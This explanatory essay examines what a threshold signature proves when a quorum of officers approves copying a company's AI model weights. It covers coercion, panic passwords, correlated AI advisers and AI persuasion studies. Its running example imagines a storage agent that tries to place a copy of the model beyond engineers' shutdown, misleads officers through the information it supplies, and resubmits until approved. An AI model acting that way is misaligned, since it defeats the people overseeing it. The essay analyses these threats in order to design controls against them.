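Hospitals have relied on second checkers for decades, often requiring two nurses to confirm a drug and its dose. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a study in which Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Where a double check was required, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

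Many checks in hospitals are "primed", meaning the first nurse tells the second what she should find. Someone who hears "this is 5 milligrams, right?" is less likely to read the label properly. The second nurse also often stands in the same busy ward looking at the same vial, so whatever confused the first nurse can confuse her too.

A review by Koyama and colleagues, summarized in Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life* (2024), also found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce medication errors compared with single checks. Westbrook and colleagues saw few independent checks, which shows that a hospital can have excellent records of double-checking without getting much checking. It also means that these findings don't show that independent checks fail. Watson and Sides similarly find that dangerous industries rely on two-person checks despite a lack of evidence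 that they work.

The US Department of Energy's standard DOE-STD-1036-93 (1993) addresses this problem. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, find the component and tick the box will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, although he may have misread the label. The standard instead describes a verifier who comes later and works through the procedure from the beginning. An officer could likewise look up the destination machine herself before reading her colleague's conclusion.

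### Correlated AI advisers

Officers who want a second opinion may ask an AI model. If all five ask the same one, its answers can influence all five decisions. Using models from different developers would not fully remove this problem, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, and also among larger and more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs.

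The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to approvals, because when the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", two advisers who are both wrong must agree. The company needs to know how often they are wrong about the same requests, which also depends on how accurate they are. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measures how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. It found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models grading other models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own. If the officers rely on an adviser that resembles the storage agent, the adviser might find the agent's request convincing for the same reason that the agent proposed it.

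Both studies tested models that are now at least a year old, mostly on exam questions, so the numbers may differ for today's models and for decisions about transferring model weights. Still, the results make it unwise to treat five AI opinions as five independent checks. The company could test candidate advisers on the same planted requests. This is much easier than testing officers because a model can judge a thousand requests in an afternoon. The company could then assign advisers that tend to miss different planted requests.

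### Talking it over

Good judgment often needs discussion, because five people who each decide alone will overlook things that one of them could have told the others. Suppose only the fourth officer knows that the company dismissed the auditor last week. A short conversation would have stopped the transfer, but without one, she refuses and the other four approve, which is more than enough for a valid signature.

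But discussion works better if people form a view first. Many signing services show how many people have already signed, and this alone can influence someone. Suppose the third officer has doubts, and she knows that two colleagues have approved the request. If everyone judges correctly 90% of the time and half of requests are harmful, each approval makes it nine times more likely that the request is safe, and her own doubts make it nine times less likely. Together they leave odds of

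9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9 to 1

that the request is safe. She could quite reasonably suppress her doubts and sign. Her approval then adds nothing to the first two, although the fourth officer will count it as a third opinion. The calculation also assumes that the first two officers judged independently, which the third officer usually can't tell.

The company can have both private judgment and discussion if it records the private judgments first. Each officer writes down whether she would approve and why, adds a long random number, and sends everyone a hash of the whole text. Without the random number, a colleague could hash a few likely texts and look for a match. Once all five hashes have arrived, the officers reveal their texts and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that nobody changed an opinion after seeing the others. The officers then discuss the decision before they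 sign. A trusted program that holds the opinions until all five are in would do the same with less work.

The discussion is there so that officers can change their minds, and it is useful to record why they do. "I didn't know the auditor had been dismissed" is a good reason because someone can check it, while "Everyone else seemed comfortable" is a warning that the officer may have deferred to the group. If only one officer approved at first and she persuaded the other four, the approval depends largely on what she told them, and someone should verify what she said before the weights leave the cluster.

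Sealed opinions take time and would be excessive for routine log transfers, but an extra hour seems worthwhile for the rare request to move a company's most capable model.

### What a record can show

Evidence of independence has to come from a record separate from the signature. Sealed opinions show that each officer committed to a view before she saw her colleagues' sealed texts, but not that she reached it independently, because the officers could have talked beforehand or an executive could have told all five what to write.

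A record of separate evidence is probably worth more. It might show that the first officer telephoned the auditor, the second looked up the machine's public key in the company's register, and the third read the contract. An attacker would have to interfere with each source to mislead all three. The company still has to check where each source came from. If the auditor's telephone number came from a directory that the storage agent maintains, the call wasn't a separate check.

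For AI advisers, the record should include the model and version each officer used, what she asked and which documents she supplied. If two officers consult models from different developers but paste in the same summary from the agent, an error in that summary can affect the advice from both models.

Unanimous approval does not prove that the officers judged independently, or that they did not. Suppose each of five officers approves 90% of legitimate requests. If they judge independently, all five approve about 59% of those requests (0.9⁵). If the other four simply copy the first officer, all five approve 90%. A single unanimous approval is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when the officers copy as when they judge independently.

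A long run of unanimous approvals looks more suspicious. If each officer again correctly approves 90% of legitimate requests, independent officers would unanimously approve 20 in a row only about once in 38,000 runs. But if the requests are routine and each officer correctly approves 99.9% of them, independent officers would produce the same run about 90% of the time. Unanimity is therefore evidence against independence only if the company knows the requests were difficult enough for careful people to disagree.

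Disagreement among signers doesn't prove that they judged independently either. If three officers follow one AI adviser and two follow another, they may regularly split three to two. The votes look like five independent judgments but reflect only two opinions, and if three signatures are enough, the first adviser's followers can produce a valid signature every time.

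## Whether the signers were free of coercion and manipulation

Three officers can each study the request to copy the weights, decide separately that it is a bad idea, and sign it anyway because someone has threatened their families. The signature still verifies, although none of them genuinely authorized the copying.

### Threats, bribes, orders and arguments

Someone who wants an officer's signature can try to get it in several ways:

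- Coercion is a credible threat to harm her, or someone she cares about, unless she signs.
- Bribery is an offer of a private benefit if she signs.
- Pressure from a superior is an order to sign, or a clear expectation that she will, from someone who controls her pay and career.
- Manipulation gets around her judgment, for example with a lie, a false emergency or flattery. It usually fails if she notices it.
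- Honest persuasion gives her reasons that the speaker believes and that she can assess for herself.

Faden and Beauchamp treat coercion as always controlling, persuasion as never controlling, and manipulation as somewhere in between. A bribed officer can refuse the money, so by their standard she may well have authorized the transfer. But she was using authority the company had delegated to her, and the company wanted her opinion of the risk.

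It can be hard to tell a threat from a bribe. Suppose an executive tells an officer that she will get a year-end bonus only if she signs. If her contract guarantees the bonus, he is threatening to withhold money she is owed. If the bonus is new, he is bribing her. If she has received one every year without any promise, and her mortgage depends on it, it isn't obvious which he is doing.

When an officer has refused every request for a year without explanation, an executive may also have good reason to warn her that she could lose the role. If he gives that warning while his own request is waiting for her signature, it may be both a fair comment on her work and a threat.

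Or he may tell the officers that the transfer has to happen by midnight. If the auditor's contract sets that deadline, he is informing them, unless he negotiated it himself so that they wouldn't have time to ask questions. In that case he is manipulating them even though his statement is true, just as he would be if he had made up the deadline.

The line between manipulation and persuasion matters most for AI systems. Suppose the storage agent drafts twenty true explanations of its request and shows the officers the one it predicts they are most likely to accept. Each officer receives only true and relevant reasons, but the agent chose them for their effect on her.

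### Physical attacks on key holders

Cryptocurrency owners call it a "wrench attack" when someone uses physical force or threats to get at their money. *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* (Moyo, 2026) cites an explanation from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, for why owners are targeted. An owner may control millions of dollars from a phone or hardware wallet and can transfer the money almost instantly and irreversibly, often without the protections a bank would provide.

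In the newest count, the security company CertiK found 52 attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise*. CertiK's July report (2026) says home invasions rose from one to 20 and kidnappings from 12 to 16, with four cases of torture and one murder in each period. The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' on the rise* adds that attackers increasingly research their victims in advance and use relatives as leverage.

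Estimates of the money involved vary with what people count. In its mid-year report, Chainalysis put the amount stolen in successful attacks so far in 2026 at more than $30 million, compared with $58 million in all of 2025. CertiK's figure for the first four months of 2026 was about $101 million, but according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto Wrench Attacks Could Reach Record High in 2026, CertiK Projects*, that included frozen funds and failed ransom demands.

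All the counts are probably too low because some victims don't report attacks. CertiK recorded 24 attacks in France in the first four months of 2026, while BeInCrypto reports that French officials counted 41, apparently over roughly the same period. Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin user, keeps a separate log. It listed 18 attacks for 2023 and 24 for 2024 when Fortune (2025) reported on it, and about 70 for 2025 according to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026). Part of any increase could come from better reporting.

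These figures show that people do use violence to get access to keys. They don't show how often a threshold has stopped an attack.

### When a threshold raises the coercer's cost

Suppose the expense and risk of coercing the five officers separately come to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 units. If any officer could sign alone, a coercer would choose the easiest, for a total of 1 unit. Under the 3-of-5 rule, he has to coerce the three easiest, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units.

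The rule works best when the officers live in different places and have no connection to one another. The coercer must then hold the first two while he reaches the third, and somebody may notice that one of them is missing. If he has a 70% chance of coercing each officer without raising an alarm, and these chances are independent, he succeeds with all three about 34% of the time.

But if all five officers work for the same executive or live under the same government, one threat might reach them all. Suppose that threat costs 4 units. The coercer will use it instead of separate threats, which cost 6. Raising the threshold to five would increase the cost of separate threats to 19, but the single threat would still cost 4. Having officers in different countries makes it harder for one government to reach them all, but it doesn't protect them from a shared employer.

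A coercer can also threaten one signer and have her deceive the rest. If he holds her son hostage, he can make her tell her colleagues that the board has approved the transfer. The colleagues then sign without feeling any pressure.

A high threshold also helps a coercer who wants to *block* a legitimate transfer. He has to threaten three officers under a 3-of-5 rule, but only one under a 5-of-5 rule.

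### Why no signature proves freedom

Suppose the company asks each officer to sign a statement that she is acting freely. A coercer who is standing behind her can demand that statement too. He can also demand a password, a fingerprint or a written reason. The argument is general:

1. The verifier decides by looking at a record, meaning everything that the officer sends.
2. Under threat, the officer can send any record that she could send freely.
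3. The coercer can check everything she sends and does, and will carry out his threat if anything differs from what he demanded.

A coercer can demand that an officer produce exactly the record a free officer would have produced. Any rule that accepts the free officer's record therefore also accepts the coerced one, and better cryptography can't change this. A video call adds some evidence, since a coerced officer's voice may shake, but free people get nervous too, and an officer who was threatened a month ago may sound calm.

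The third premise can fail. If the officer and the company share a secret that the coercer can't test, or if he leaves her alone for a while, she can send a duress signal, something that looks right to him but that the company recognizes as a sign of coercion.

A duress signal is good evidence of coercion, but its absence is much weaker evidence that a signer acted freely, because a frightened officer may not dare to send one and a bribed officer has no reason to.

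### Panic passwords

Some burglar alarms give the owner two codes. The regular code turns the alarm off, and the panic code appears to do the same but silently calls for help. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) examines when such schemes work. It assumes the coercer knows how the system works and can watch what the victim types. It also assumes he can make her log in several times, or have her write down her passwords so that he can choose the order in which she enters them.

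The two-code scheme works fairly well against a burglar who must avoid the alarm. Using both codes would call the police, so his best attack is to make the owner write them down and then pick one at random himself, which succeeds half the time. But the scheme fails against someone who needs only one real action, such as a bank transfer, and expects to be gone before the police arrive. He can make the victim use both codes, and the regular one will authorize the transfer.

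Clark and Hengartner propose a defense against coercers who can't stay long. If anyone enters two different passwords within a set time, the account locks until well after the coercer has to leave. It locks regardless of which password came first, so he gets one attempt and can't tell whether he used the real one. This fails if he knows that the victim logged in normally just before he arrived, because a lock then reveals that she gave him the panic password.

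An employer or an abusive partner can come back after the lock ends. For this case, Clark and Hengartner propose a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and anything else produces an error. The victim can invent panic passwords for as long as the coercer keeps asking, and the real one is still hard to guess, since a dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 2^73 combinations. Clark and Hengartner expected the design to treat many typing mistakes as errors instead of panic signals, but they had no data.

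The officers face an extra difficulty, because other people can check their signatures. If a panic password made an officer's device return an invalid partial response, a coercer with her public key could detect it. The device therefore has to sign properly and alert someone who can stop the release program. Even then, a coercer waiting for the weights will notice when they don't arrive. The company could send a decoy model, but he could test it, or demand another password to see whether it produces a different model.

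The alert also has to reach someone trustworthy. Clark and Hengartner assume that the server isn't working with the coercer. If the coercer is the executive in charge of the security office, he learns from the silent alarm that the officer has disobeyed.

### Fake voting credentials

A digitally signed ballot makes coercion easy, even if the vote on it is encrypted. A coercer can give a voter a completed ballot to cast and look for it on the public list, or demand her signing key and check it against her public key. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) presents a voting scheme that prevents both checks.

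Each voter privately receives a secret credential when she registers, and the registrar publishes an encrypted copy. She votes by anonymously posting a ballot with her encrypted credential attached. The officials counting the votes shuffle the ballots, compare the encrypted credentials with the published list without revealing whose they are, and discard any ballot whose credential doesn't match one on the list.

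A voter under threat makes up a credential and gives it to the coercer. He can vote with it and see his ballot appear on the public list, but the officials will discard that ballot. The voter uses her real credential to vote when she is alone. The coercer can find out how many ballots the officials discarded, but not which voters gave out fake credentials.

The scheme fails if the coercer interferes with registration or watches the voter throughout the election. A majority of the counting officials, working together, could also tell a fake credential from a real one, so most of them have to be honest.

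Even when the voting scheme works as intended, the tally may reveal that a voter disobeyed her coercer. Juels and colleagues therefore promise only that the coercer learns practically nothing beyond the final tally. Suppose he orders her to stay home and knows that the other hundred people will all vote. If the tally shows 101 votes, he can tell that she voted. Large elections usually hide individuals because nobody can predict everyone else's vote.

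A vote is much harder to keep secret among only five officers. If the coercer knows that two of them will approve a request and two will refuse, the outcome reveals the fifth officer's vote, however well the system hides it.

Fake credentials also don't work directly with FROST, because the coordinator can check each partial response against the officer's public key. To use them, the company would have to hold a secret vote first and let its servers sign the result, so the signature would be evidence only about the servers.

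### Devices that report a break-in

In 1942, German intelligence captured Lauwers, a radio operator for the Allied underground in the Netherlands. His security check was to corrupt every sixteenth letter of his messages, and he was supposed to leave it out if captured. The Germans knew such checks existed and had three of his earlier messages. In two of them, the sixteenth letter happened to be the "o" in "stop", so he told them his check was to misspell that word. They believed him. London received messages without the real check and took the omission for carelessness.

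*Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues, 2000) describes a cryptographic version and takes its name from the German term for this kind of radio deception. In the simplest scheme, a device adds a short code to each message. Only a monitoring center that shares the device's starting key can check the code. After each message, the device computes a new key from the current one and erases the old key. If it detects a break-in, it replaces the current key with a random one and continues operating as before.

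The thief may have recorded all the earlier codes, and he can read the key in the device. But he can't compute the earlier keys from it, so he can't tell whether it belongs to the same sequence. His own messages carry wrong codes, which the center recognizes. Even a 10-bit code is enough, since a wrong one passes by chance only once in 1,024 times.

The scheme requires no action from the holder, but it works only if the device detects the break-in. The device won't react if a threatened officer unlocks it normally, so the scheme protects against thieves more than coercers. A panic password could let the officer trigger the same change of key.

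Håstad and colleagues also warn that anyone who can alter the codes on their way to the center can cause false alarms, unless a second layer of authentication protects the codes. People who see many false alarms learn to ignore alarms, as London did.

### Receipts and vote-selling

A multisig makes officers accountable by showing who signed, but this also lets a briber withhold payment until an officer's signature appears. The briber and the officer don't need to trust each other, because a blockchain program could hold the money and release it automatically once she signs. A combined signature hides the signers from the public, but a briber who follows the signing session can check the officer's partial response against her public key.

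Election researchers call a voting system receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. Juels and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop a coercer who orders someone not to vote, or who takes her key and votes in her place. Panic passwords help against vote-buying as well as coercion, because a buyer can't be sure the seller used her real password. But Clark and Hengartner found no way to combine panic passwords with a receipt that lets a voter confirm her real vote counted, because the coercer could ask to see the receipt.

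The company can't fully resolve this conflict, but it can limit who sees the receipts. Boneh and Komlo's scheme would suit it well if the board's audit committee held the tracing key, because only the holder of that key can identify the signers. An officer could still film herself signing and send the video to a briber. For five employees in positions of trust, that risk is probably smaller than the risk of having no record of who approved a transfer.

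### Persuasion by the system that wants approval

An AI system that can talk the officers into signing doesn't need threats or bribes. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons AI might become more persuasive than people. For example, it doesn't get tired, has no reputation to protect, and can write many replies and choose the most effective one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI persuaders directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and since revised. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal in a text chat with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes,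 and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's further lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

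The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but still lost.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI models seem to have won by giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner gave them false information.

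It isn't clear how much of this applies to the officers. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and a 13-point shift in agreement may not change a decision unless the person was already close to deciding the other way. The officers know more about their subject, but that may not protect them much, since AI's lead was still 5.4 points among relatively well-informed participants, compared with 7.0 among less informed ones. AI's effect shrank to 1.9 points after five to ten months, but an officer who signs the same afternoon would decide before it had time to fade.

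Persuasion doesn't by itself undermine authorization. If the agent shows an officer the auditor's signed contract and she changes her mind, she has learned something relevant. If it tells her something false about who can use the model, she doesn't understand the transfer. The same may be true if it makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, roughly what the unrestricted models did, because she can't check them all and may be impressed by how many there are.

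The twenty drafts are a harder case. Lawyers also choose the arguments most likely to work, and we still regard judges as making their own decisions. But a judge hears from the other side, while an officer may hear only from the agent. To test whether her approval depended on hearing only one side, it is reasonable to ask whether she would still approve the transfer after someone equally skilled had made the best case against it.

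The company can apply this test by having a person or a separate AI system argue against each important request. It can also limit the agent to one short written statement. In the experiments, shorter and slower messages reduced the models' effect by about 4 points, but the models were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Delay, private refusal and protection

A mandatory delay between signing and transfer helps against a coercer who can't stay long, provided an officer can cancel the request in private after he leaves. The delay has to apply to every request, because if only suspicious requests were delayed, the coercer would know from the delay that the officer had raised the alarm.

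A delay can also make things worse for a hostage, because a kidnapper may hold her until the transfer is complete. Fortune reports that French commandos freed a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger after two days, so some kidnappers would wait out a 24-hour delay. And if one officer can cancel a request, one threatened officer can block a legitimate transfer. The company should probably accept that risk, since it can resubmit a canceled request but can't recover the weights after a transfer.

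Delay doesn't help against an executive who sees the officers every day. The officers need a way to refuse without him knowing, so the company could announce only that a request has failed, without saying who refused or how many did. With five officers, this gives them limited protection. If he pressed all five to sign and the request failed, at least three of them refused, so if he blamed one at random, he would have at least a 60% chance of being right.

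Juels and colleagues suggest that election officials could add blank and invalid ballots to hide what individual voters did. The company could similarly give the board's audit committee a secret veto, so that a failed request would no longer prove that any officer had refused.

Officers also need protection if the executive finds out that they refused to sign. Someone other than the person who wants the transfer should set their pay, and removing an officer from the quorum should require the board's consent. One or two officers could work for another organization. An auditor can check whether this protection works by finding out what happened to officers who refused. If they all lost their roles within a year, the written policy does little to protect them. If nobody has refused, the auditor can't tell whether the policy works.

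Protecting officers who refuse to sign doesn't change the signature, so a company whose officers can safely refuse may produce exactly the same bits as one whose officers can't. To find out whether officers can safely refuse, a verifier has to read their employment contracts, look at what happened after past refusals, and talk to the officers without their manager present.

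## Which gaps matter when a quorum gates an AI action

A valid signature on the request to copy the weights leaves six conditions of genuine authorization unproven, and evidence for each one costs money or officers' time. How much each deserves depends on what the company wants the quorum to stop. The same request could be harmful for four quite different reasons:

- An honest mistake. The storage agent intends to send an auditor an old test model, but it looks up the wrong hash and names the company's most capable model instead.
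- An AI system acting outside its mandate, meaning the set of actions that people have allowed it. Engineers told the agent to keep the model available at all times, and it tries to put a copy on a machine they can't switch off.
- An outside intruder. A foreign intelligence service has broken into the company's network and wants the weights on its own server.
- A few leaders using AI to take power. The chief executive and two allies want a private copy without safeguards, which they plan to run where neither the board nor any government can watch.

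The ratings below are judgments about this company, not measurements. Each combines how likely a danger is to arise through a gap and how little protection would remain if it did.

| What the signature doesn't show | Honest mistake | AI outside its mandate | Outside intruder | Leaders taking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holders used their own key shares | Important | Crucial | Crucial | Important |
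| They are different people | Important | Minor | Important | Important |
| They saw the action | Important | Important | Crucial | Minor |
| They understood it | Crucial | Important | Important | Important |
| They judged independently | Important | Crucial | Important | Important |
| They were free of coercion and manipulation | Minor | Important | Important | Crucial |

### An honest mistake

When the agent picks the wrong model by accident, nobody has tampered with keys or screens, and the officers' devices correctly show that the request covers the most capable model. To catch the mistake, an officer must know that the auditor's contract covers only the old model and realize how much the difference matters. The other officers add more protection when they judge the request independently, but if none of the officers understands it, five sincere approvals are worth no more than one.

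An officer who notices the mistake also needs a way to act on it. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of noticing, independently of the others. Under the 3-of-5 rule, at least three have to notice to block the transfer, because if only two notice, the other three can still sign. The transfer is therefore blocked half the time. If a single officer can pause the request until someone has looked into her concern, the company catches the mistake with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But this also allows more false alarms. If each officer wrongly pauses 5% of good requests, about 23% of good requests will be paused by someone. That would be intolerable for routine backups, but an hour's delay hardly matters for a transfer that happens twice a year.

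### An AI system outside its mandate

An agent trying to put a copy on an outside machine can get a valid signature either by using the officers' key shares itself or by getting the officers to approve.

The agent might be able to use the shares without persuading anybody, because it manages the disks that hold their backups or because three officers have given copies to AI assistants that sign whatever another agent asks for. The link from key to person is therefore crucial here, and no system that the agent controls or can instruct should be able to sign.

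If the company has closed that route, the most serious remaining gap may be that the officers all depend on information from the agent. The agent wrote the request, the summary and the supporting analysis, so misleading all five officers takes it no more work than misleading one. They can all believe a false story about who owns the destination machine even if each uses her own device, sees an accurate display, understands what she reads and feels no pressure.

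The agent can also try again. Suppose each version of its documents has a 2% chance of convincing enough officers, independently of earlier versions. If it can revise and resubmit after every refusal, its chance of success within 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. The company should therefore show officers any earlier refusals and require a person to approve a resubmission.

It is less clear that adding signers can't help. Suppose the agent's documents mislead everyone who relies on them, but each officer has a 30% chance of checking another source and discovering the problem. The number of officers then matters, but the effect depends on what an officer can do when she discovers it:

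| Officers | Harmful request passes if a majority can approve it | Harmful request passes if any officer can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 4% |

Adding officers makes things slightly worse under majority rule, because most of them rely on the agent, but it helps a lot if any one officer can stop the request. If no officer checks a source other than the agent, the request always passes under either rule, however many officers there are.

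The claim about shared information holds when every signer reads only what the agent supplies. A new signer helps if she has a separate source of information and can stop the transfer. Giving the existing officers a separate source would usually be easier. For example, one of them could ask the engineer who set the agent's task whether anybody wanted a copy outside the cluster. In this case nobody did, and that fact might be missing from the agent's analysis.

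With a trusted display, the agent can't hide which model the request names or which machine will receive it. The agent can still mislead the officers about the reason for the transfer, what the auditor agreed to, or what the destination machine will do with the copy.

### An outside intruder

The foreign intelligence service would prefer to avoid the officers entirely. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, intruders apparently obtained signatures from the exchange's internal signing service without any decision by a key holder. At Bybit, real people signed, but a compromised website had shown them a different transaction. These two gaps matter most against an intruder because either one lets him get a valid signature without giving anyone a reason to refuse.

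An officer's understanding of the risk helps less at this stage. She may know exactly why copying the weights is dangerous and still approve it if her screen shows a log backup. Once each approval requires a touch on a device with a trusted display, the intruder has to deceive the officers about the context, bribe them or threaten them. Their independence still matters, because he might send all five a forged message from the auditor, but he now needs their cooperation and may leave witnesses.

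### Whether the link to a person comes first

We can ask whether a signer understood and acted freely only if someone used the key deliberately. The link from key to person therefore comes first logically, and some people would put it first for every purpose. But this logical order doesn't mean the company should spend most of its money on that link.

Let q be the probability that someone other than the officers can use enough key shares to sign a harmful request. Let f be the probability that the officers approve it because they have been misled, if the request has to go through them. The company stops the request with probability

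(1 − q)(1 − f).

The two gaps enter this formula in the same way. The link seems to come first because better information for the officers doesn't help if q is 1, but better protection for their keys doesn't help if f is 1 either. With q at 2% and f at 20%, the company stops 78.4% of harmful requests. Halving q raises this to 79.2%, and halving f raises it to 88.2%.

Finding the larger gap matters even more against an intelligent adversary, because he can choose how to attack. If he can steal a quorum of keys, he has no reason to spend months deceiving officers. If the keys are secure, he will try to deceive the officers instead, and further spending on key protection won't hinder him much.

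Fixing the link still comes first in the schedule, even where misinformation is the larger remaining risk. The company can buy suitable devices and register them in person within weeks, and that work protects every later request, whereas information about a particular transfer has to be checked each time.

The known thefts don't show which gap is larger for AI systems. Outsiders who wanted money committed most of them, so they involve stolen access and false screens. A company can't learn from them how often an AI agent's own analysis will mislead a careful quorum.

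### Leaders and willing accomplices

Suppose the chief executive and her two allies are three of the five officers. Each uses her own key share on her own device. They are different people, the display is accurate, and they fully understand the transfer. Each has considered it separately and wants it, and nobody has threatened or deceived them. All seven premises hold, so three people have genuinely authorized the copy. The quorum has still failed, because the company adopted it to keep a small group from taking the model for themselves.

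The company chose the wrong signers, or gave people with the same interest enough shares to act without anyone else, so better evidence about these signers would not help.

If the leaders hold no shares, they have to recruit or pressure the officers. Suppose each officer they approach has a 50% chance of agreeing, a 30% chance of quietly refusing, and a 20% chance of reporting them. They approach the five officers one at a time, and a single report ends the plan. They succeed about 71% of the time if they need one signature and about 31% of the time if they need three.

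If the leaders appoint the officers, they can choose loyal ones. If these officers each agree 95% of the time, refuse quietly 3% and report 2%, the leaders get three signatures about 94% of the time. Adding a few more loyal officers and raising the threshold would barely change that. But if the rule also required signatures from two outside holders who behave like the original officers, the leaders' chance would fall to about 23%. The outside holders could be a member of the board's audit committee and someone from an independent organization, neither of whom would depend on the executive for a job.

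When the officers aren't already the leaders' allies, the most important gap is that a threshold signature can't show whether they signed under pressure. Leaders control the officers' pay and promotions, and often the official account of why an action is necessary. A misleading display matters less, because leaders can tell the officers plainly what they want and punish them for refusing.

AI makes this purpose more important because leaders have traditionally needed many people to carry out a plan, and those engineers, guards and clerks could refuse, work slowly or tell someone. If AI agents do that work, the five officers may be among the few people left who have to agree. Their refusal is useful only if the leaders can't get around it, so replacing the release program or changing its public key should also require the outside holders' signatures.

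### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a list of names. Under Article 14(5), an organization that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended law.

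The rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

It also doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and moved the rules for high-risk systems of this type from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review). The amendment generally exempts systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterward (Council of the EU, 2026). Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

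Article 14(5) is strongest on the number of people, because it counts human beings rather than accounts. The European Commission's *Article 12* adds that the system's logs must identify the people who verified each result. Article 14(5)'s training and competence requirements help with understanding. Another part of Article 14 requires providers to supply systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.

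The Act requires less independence than the word "separately" suggests. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, allow both people to work for the same organization, and one of them can be the person operating the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, automatic log entries for the separate verifications could be enough. Two colleagues could therefore look at the same screen a minute apart, with the second already knowing what the first decided, and still leave a satisfactory log.

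The recital justifies the rule by the harm an incorrect match can do to someone, so the rule mainly protects against honest mistakes. It suits that purpose fairly well because two trained people can compare the photographs themselves instead of relying on the system's result. The AI company's officers have nothing similar to compare the weights with, and Article 14(5) wouldn't cover their decision anyway.

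### Two-party control over model weights

Anthropic has described a two-party control that is much closer to the running example. It said in July 2023 that it was introducing such controls, and a May 2025 report from the company explains how its system works. An employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

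The physical key helps show that whoever is using the employee's account has more than a stolen password. The second party adds another person, who can assess the justification. The short duration prevents an old permission from remaining usable for months, as one did at Ronin. The report doesn't explain what the second party sees or has to check, so it is weaker evidence that this person understands the request and decides independently.

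Anthropic also openly excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the security standard that the report implements. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Those are the people who would use the two-party control, so the standard didn't cover a requester and an approver who work together. State programs that specifically target the company, such as the intelligence service in the running example, were out of scope too.

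The control is one of more than 100. Another limits how fast data can leave the Anthropic computing environments that hold the weights, which would help even if both people were accomplices. If the limit were 20 megabits per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about nine days to leave. That would give a security team time to notice a transfer that two people had approved, as long as the accomplices couldn't change the limit.

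The same report says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helps people review routine code changes in repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, especially changes to less sensitive files. This saves reviewers time, but if a similar model wrote the change, the review may miss a mistake that model also missed.

These details describe 2025 practice under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, so the control's scope and operation may now differ.

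### Signed records of approval

Several proposals from 2026 would attach a signed record of human approval to an AI agent's actions. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that travels with a task as one agent passes it to another. The token records who authorized the task, the intent in ordinary language, and limits such as whether the agents may send data over a network. It expires after 24 hours by default and works in only one session.

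Each time an agent passes the task on, the token gains an entry that describes the action. A new signature covers this entry, all the previous ones and the original authorization, so nobody without the signing key can remove or alter an entry without detection.

In the current version, the token's issuer makes all these signatures with one key. The signatures therefore show what the issuer recorded, but they don't prove that the named agents took part. If the issuer is a company's server, they don't prove that the named human took part either. An intruder who controls the server could create a validly signed record of an approval that never happened. Dalugoda's threat model excludes theft of the issuer's key.

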